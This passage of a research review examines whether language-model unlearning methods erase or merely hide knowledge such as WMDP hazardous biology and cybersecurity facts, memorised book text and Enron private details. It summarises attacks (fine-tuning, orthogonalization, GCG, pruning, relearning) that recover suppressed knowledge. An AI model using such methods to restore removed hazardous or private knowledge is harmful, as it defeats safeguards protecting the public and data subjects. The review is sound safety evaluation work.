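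| Material | How the models learned it | Possible source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | Original training | Exam shortcuts can raise a score without any knowledge returning |
| Cybersecurity (WMDP) | Original training | Small models know little of it, so there is little to recover |
| Exam subjects (MMLU) | Original training | A model can reason its way to some answers |
| Dates of events | Original training | Famous events appear often, and frequent facts are harder to unlearn |
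| Harry Potter | Original training, sometimes with fine-tuning | The web is full of summaries that the forget set doesn't cover |
| Fictitious authors (TOFU), made-up birthdays | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuned facts may be easier to erase; TOFU also contains clues |
| Private data | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuned facts may be easier to erase; some email addresses follow from names |

Most of these features would make unlearning look worse than it is. Fine-tuning could make it look better, because recently taught facts may be easier to remove. Developers mostly want to remove what a model learned in its original training, so success with fine-tuned facts may not carry over.

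### Birthdays that stayed forgotten

The clearest exception to the finding that unlearning only hides knowledge is the made-up birthdays that Deeb and Roger taught Llama 3 by fine-tuning. After unlearning with either gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate under RTT was below 35% for the birthdays, compared with at least 88% for real facts. The rate for the birthdays was high only after RMU.

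A 35% recovery rate overstates how much knowledge the attack brought back, because a never-taught model reached up to 31.2% accuracy after the same attack. If the original model gets about 98% of the birthdays right after the attack, a 35% recovery rate means an accuracy of about 34%. The attack then brought back at most about three of the 67 points between the never-taught model and the original, or less than 5%.

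Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes to a model, which are easy to reverse. If so, tests on fine-tuned facts overestimate how well unlearning works. They recommend testing on knowledge from original training, but they tried only one fine-tuned dataset.

Alternatively, RTT may have failed to bring out birthdays that were still in the weights. The model with deliberately hidden birthdays is evidence against this, since RTT raised its accuracy from 35% to 83%. That model was meant to be a hard case, because its retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, which pushed it to hide some birthdays while still giving others. Hiding them took an extensive search for settings and several attempts, but RTT brought them back without repeated attempts.

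So RTT can recover hidden birthdays, even from a model built to hide them person by person. In that model, gradient difference could change only the layers that didn't hold the birthdays, but in the main experiment it could also change the layers that did. The simplest explanation for the low recovery in the main experiment is that gradient difference had erased most of the birthdays. RMU's high recovery rate fits this explanation, because RMU, as Li and colleagues designed it, changes only three layers.

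The comparison is imperfect because the stress test also used a different retain set and applied the loss only to the numbers. Deeb and Roger caution that their artificial model may not hide knowledge the way ordinary unlearning does.

The exception is also weak evidence for a general claim about fine-tuned facts, because changing a few entries can reverse it. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names accidentally appeared more than once with different birthdays, and RTT recovered the forgotten information. After a reviewer's question, Deeb and Roger found and replaced the duplicates, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and training on wrong answers. They don't explain the change.

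### Cybersecurity

Łucki and colleagues tested their attacks on cybersecurity questions as well as biology questions, but put the cybersecurity results in an appendix because they were more volatile. The original Zephyr-7B scored only 42.6% on the cybersecurity questions, less than 18 points above guessing, compared with 39 points above guessing on biology.

| WMDP cybersecurity accuracy | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
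|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 27.7% | 32.7% | 33.5% |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 41.7% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Orthogonalization | 41.6% | 23.4% | 36.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 30.0% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Enhanced GCG | 35.3% | 37.0% | 36.7% |
| Pruning | 41.8% | 33.1% | 33.6% |

For RMU, the results support the finding that unlearning only hides knowledge. Fine-tuning restored 94% of the lost accuracy, the same share as on biology questions, and orthogonalization and pruning restored about as much.

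The NPO results are harder to interpret. NPO had lowered the cybersecurity score by only ten points, so the model still had over two-fifths of its margin over guessing before any attack. Orthogonalization then damaged the model so badly that its MMLU score fell to the level of guessing. When Łucki and colleagues used a variant that cancelled a direction in just one layer, the cybersecurity score rose to 35.0%, recovering about a quarter of what NPO had removed, and the MMLU score did not collapse.

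Chance matters more here too. With 1,987 questions, a score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, which is a ninth of the accuracy that NPO removed. On biology, the standard error was only about a twenty-fifth of the accuracy that NPO removed there. Small differences between the attacks on NPO could therefore be due to chance.

### Names, titles and copied text

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu and colleagues tried to make models relearn several kinds of material by training them on text that left out the answers. In an experiment on copyrighted text, they fine-tuned Llama 2 until it had memorised eight paragraphs of a Harry Potter novel, then made it unlearn them. Next, they trained it on general facts about the main characters, written by GPT-4. They then gave the model the first half of each of 15 short passages and used ROUGE-L to compare its continuations with the book.

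| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| KL minimisation | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| NPO | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| SCRUB | 0.03 | 0.44 |

Before unlearning, the model scored 0.84. A model that had not memorised the paragraphs scored 0.14 both before and after training on the same character facts, so the text can't have come from those facts. The test used only fifteen passages from one book, but the effect is large. The model had learned these paragraphs by fine-tuning, so fine-tuned material can return after unlearning.

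Hu and colleagues recovered names and titles less often after heavier unlearning. In one test, they trained the unlearned model on Harry Potter passages, leaving out every sentence that mentioned Hermione Granger, and checked whether it could name her again. In another, they trained it on one book title by each of ten TOFU authors and checked whether it could produce the authors' other titles. Both attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but the best result after 30 steps of unlearning on TOFU was 40%, presumably four authors out of ten. A model that had never been taught the TOFU material produced none of the other titles after training on the same text.

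Heavier unlearning may have removed some of the book titles, but it also badly damaged the model, which answered one question about an author's books by repeating fragments such as "His name. He is yes." The attack may have failed because the model could no longer write a sensible answer.

Hu and colleagues removed the answer options from 70 WMDP questions and had GPT-4 grade the written answers from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr averaged 5.9. Five unlearning methods lowered the average to between 1.1 and 2.2, and then training the unlearned models on general background text raised it to between 5.0 and 6.2. Without answer options, the models can't have recovered by using shortcuts in them. But GPT-4 may have given credit to relevant answers that were wrong, and the experiment had no comparison model that was never taught the material.

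RMU behaved differently. Relearning raised its multiple-choice accuracy from 31% to 48%, close to the original 52%, but raised the grade for written answers only from 1.9 to 2.2. An adaptive attack that used knowledge of which layer RMU had changed raised the grade to 4.8, although multiple-choice accuracy was then only 40%. A study that tested only relearning could therefore have concluded that RMU hides knowledge if it used multiple-choice questions, or that RMU removes it if it used written answers.

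Hu and colleagues also suggest that some facts may return more easily than others because the model saw them more often in training. They trained Llama 2 on lists of common first names in which the name Mark followed Anthony a varying number of times. After unlearning, they trained the model on text that stopped at Anthony and checked whether it would continue with Mark. In the longest version of this attack, it did so in every test if the pair had occurred seven times, in 23% of tests if it had occurred three times, and never if it had occurred once.

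A random birthday resembles the pair that occurred once, because little else in the training data connects the name with the year. Hermione appears repeatedly with the same friends, so text about them can bring her name back. But this experiment can't separate the strength of a connection from repetition. The dates of real events also returned, even though the attacker's facts were unrelated to them.

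### Private data

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 unlearning methods on personal details from Enron's internal emails, which a US regulator had made public. They fine-tuned a three-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 on these details and on news articles. They then applied each unlearning method to a fifth of the details, and attacked the resulting models by fine-tuning them on 50 examples.

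Chen and colleagues also attacked the original model and a never-taught model, which are the two controls needed to calculate the share of knowledge recovered. The table shows four of the methods. The last column measures utility, the quality of the model's answers about the news articles.

| Model | Details given when asked | After fine-tuning attack | Share recovered | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
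| Original | 14.5% | 60.6% | 100% | 27.4 |
| Never-taught | 0.02% | 13.1% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 54.3% | 87% | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 56.8% | 92% | 23.8 |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 0.0% | 66.0% | 111% | 10.0 |
| RMU | 0.0% | 18.3% | 11% | 8.4 |

The attack quadrupled the score of the original model, which had been showing only a small part of what it knew. The attack on NPO and the two controls used three passes over the examples, while the attack on the other three methods used ten. The extra passes may be why the share for refusal training exceeds 100%. NPO's 92% is therefore the most reliable figure, and it supports the verdict.

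Details that were not used in unlearning provide further support. After gradient ascent, the model almost stopped giving these too. Chen and colleagues call this a "ripple effect" and found it was strongest for details whose gradients (the changes to the weights that training on them would cause) resembled those of the unlearned details. Every question used the same template, so a simpler description is that the model had stopped answering this kind of question. The attack then brought back 54.3% of the details the model had been trained to forget and 54.7% of the others. If gradient ascent had erased specific details, one would expect fewer of those to return than of the others.

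RMU resisted the attack, but its utility fell by more than two-thirds, so it may have damaged the model instead of removing the knowledge. Gradient ascent is a better counterexample. When Chen and colleagues had it unlearn half of the details instead of a fifth, the attack recovered only 30.8%, a share of 37%, and utility was still 26.0. As with the birthdays, a crude method seems to have removed a good part of what the model learned in fine-tuning. The extra data didn't help NPO, whose share stayed at 92%.

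Chen and colleagues also tested birth dates and birthplaces from TOFU, which are similar to Deeb and Roger's birthdays. The share recovered was 61% for gradient ascent and 91% for NPO. So birth details learned through fine-tuning can come back after unlearning, and the way a model learned a fact can't by itself explain why Deeb and Roger's random birthdays did not. But the test had only 84 questions about the unlearned details, and Chen and colleagues describe the recovery rate as unstable and sensitive to the examples used for fine-tuning.

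The 19 methods give less coverage than the number suggests, because eight of them had barely hidden the details before the attack. Four of those eight made the model reveal more than it had before unlearning. Chen and colleagues used one learning rate for every method and chose the other settings to preserve utility. Poor tuning is a fair complaint about those eight, but it doesn't explain the results for NPO, which had almost completely suppressed the details.

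### Small changes to the questions

Thaker and colleagues changed the benchmarks instead of attacking the models. In harmless MMLU questions, they replaced one wrong answer option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in WMDP's forget text. Accuracy fell by 27% for the RMU version of Zephyr and by 12% for the original. On college biology, it fell by 20% and 2%, respectively.

A model trained with RMU thus seems to respond partly to words associated with the forget set, whatever the question is about. This fits suppression better than removal, because losing some facts about viruses should not make a model fail at unrelated questions. This sensitivity also means that standard MMLU scores overstate how much utility RMU preserves.

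For TOFU, they put two questions into one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A model trained to refuse tended to refuse both, while a model unlearned by gradient ascent answered the retained question about as well as when it was asked alone. They also built a filter that withholds the answer whenever a forgotten author's name appears in the question or the answer. Without changing any weights, it blocked at least 99.7% of the questions about forgotten authors and none of those about retained ones. A good score on TOFU's own questions is therefore not evidence that the knowledge was removed, and a failure under relearning is better evidence about the weights than that score.

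### Skills

RTT can't test whether a model has lost a skill, such as programming, because a skill doesn't divide into independent facts. Training on some programming problems makes a model better at others, so a higher score after RTT wouldn't show that the skill had remained in the weights after unlearning.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limit. WMDP's cybersecurity section includes questions that test skills, such as which inputs make a piece of code return a certain value. Deeb and Roger removed these questions by searching for phrases like "What is the output". Łucki and colleagues used all 1,987 cybersecurity questions, so their scores reflect both factual knowledge and skills.

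A model that was never taught to code would provide the missing comparison, but building one would mean filtering all code out of the training data and retraining from scratch. This comparison matters because someone who wants to write malicious software needs programming skill more than any single fact.

The conclusion that unlearning only hides knowledge is best supported for hazardous biology and the dates of events, which models learned in their original training and recovered using text that didn't contain the answers. The results for RMU on cybersecurity and for NPO on emails and memorised text also support it. The results for random birthdays and for gradient ascent on half of the Enron details weaken it, but only for facts taught by fine-tuning. Besides skills, the main untested cases are private details and long passages of text that a model learned in its original training, which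 are the cases that deletion requests and copyright claims are most likely to concern.
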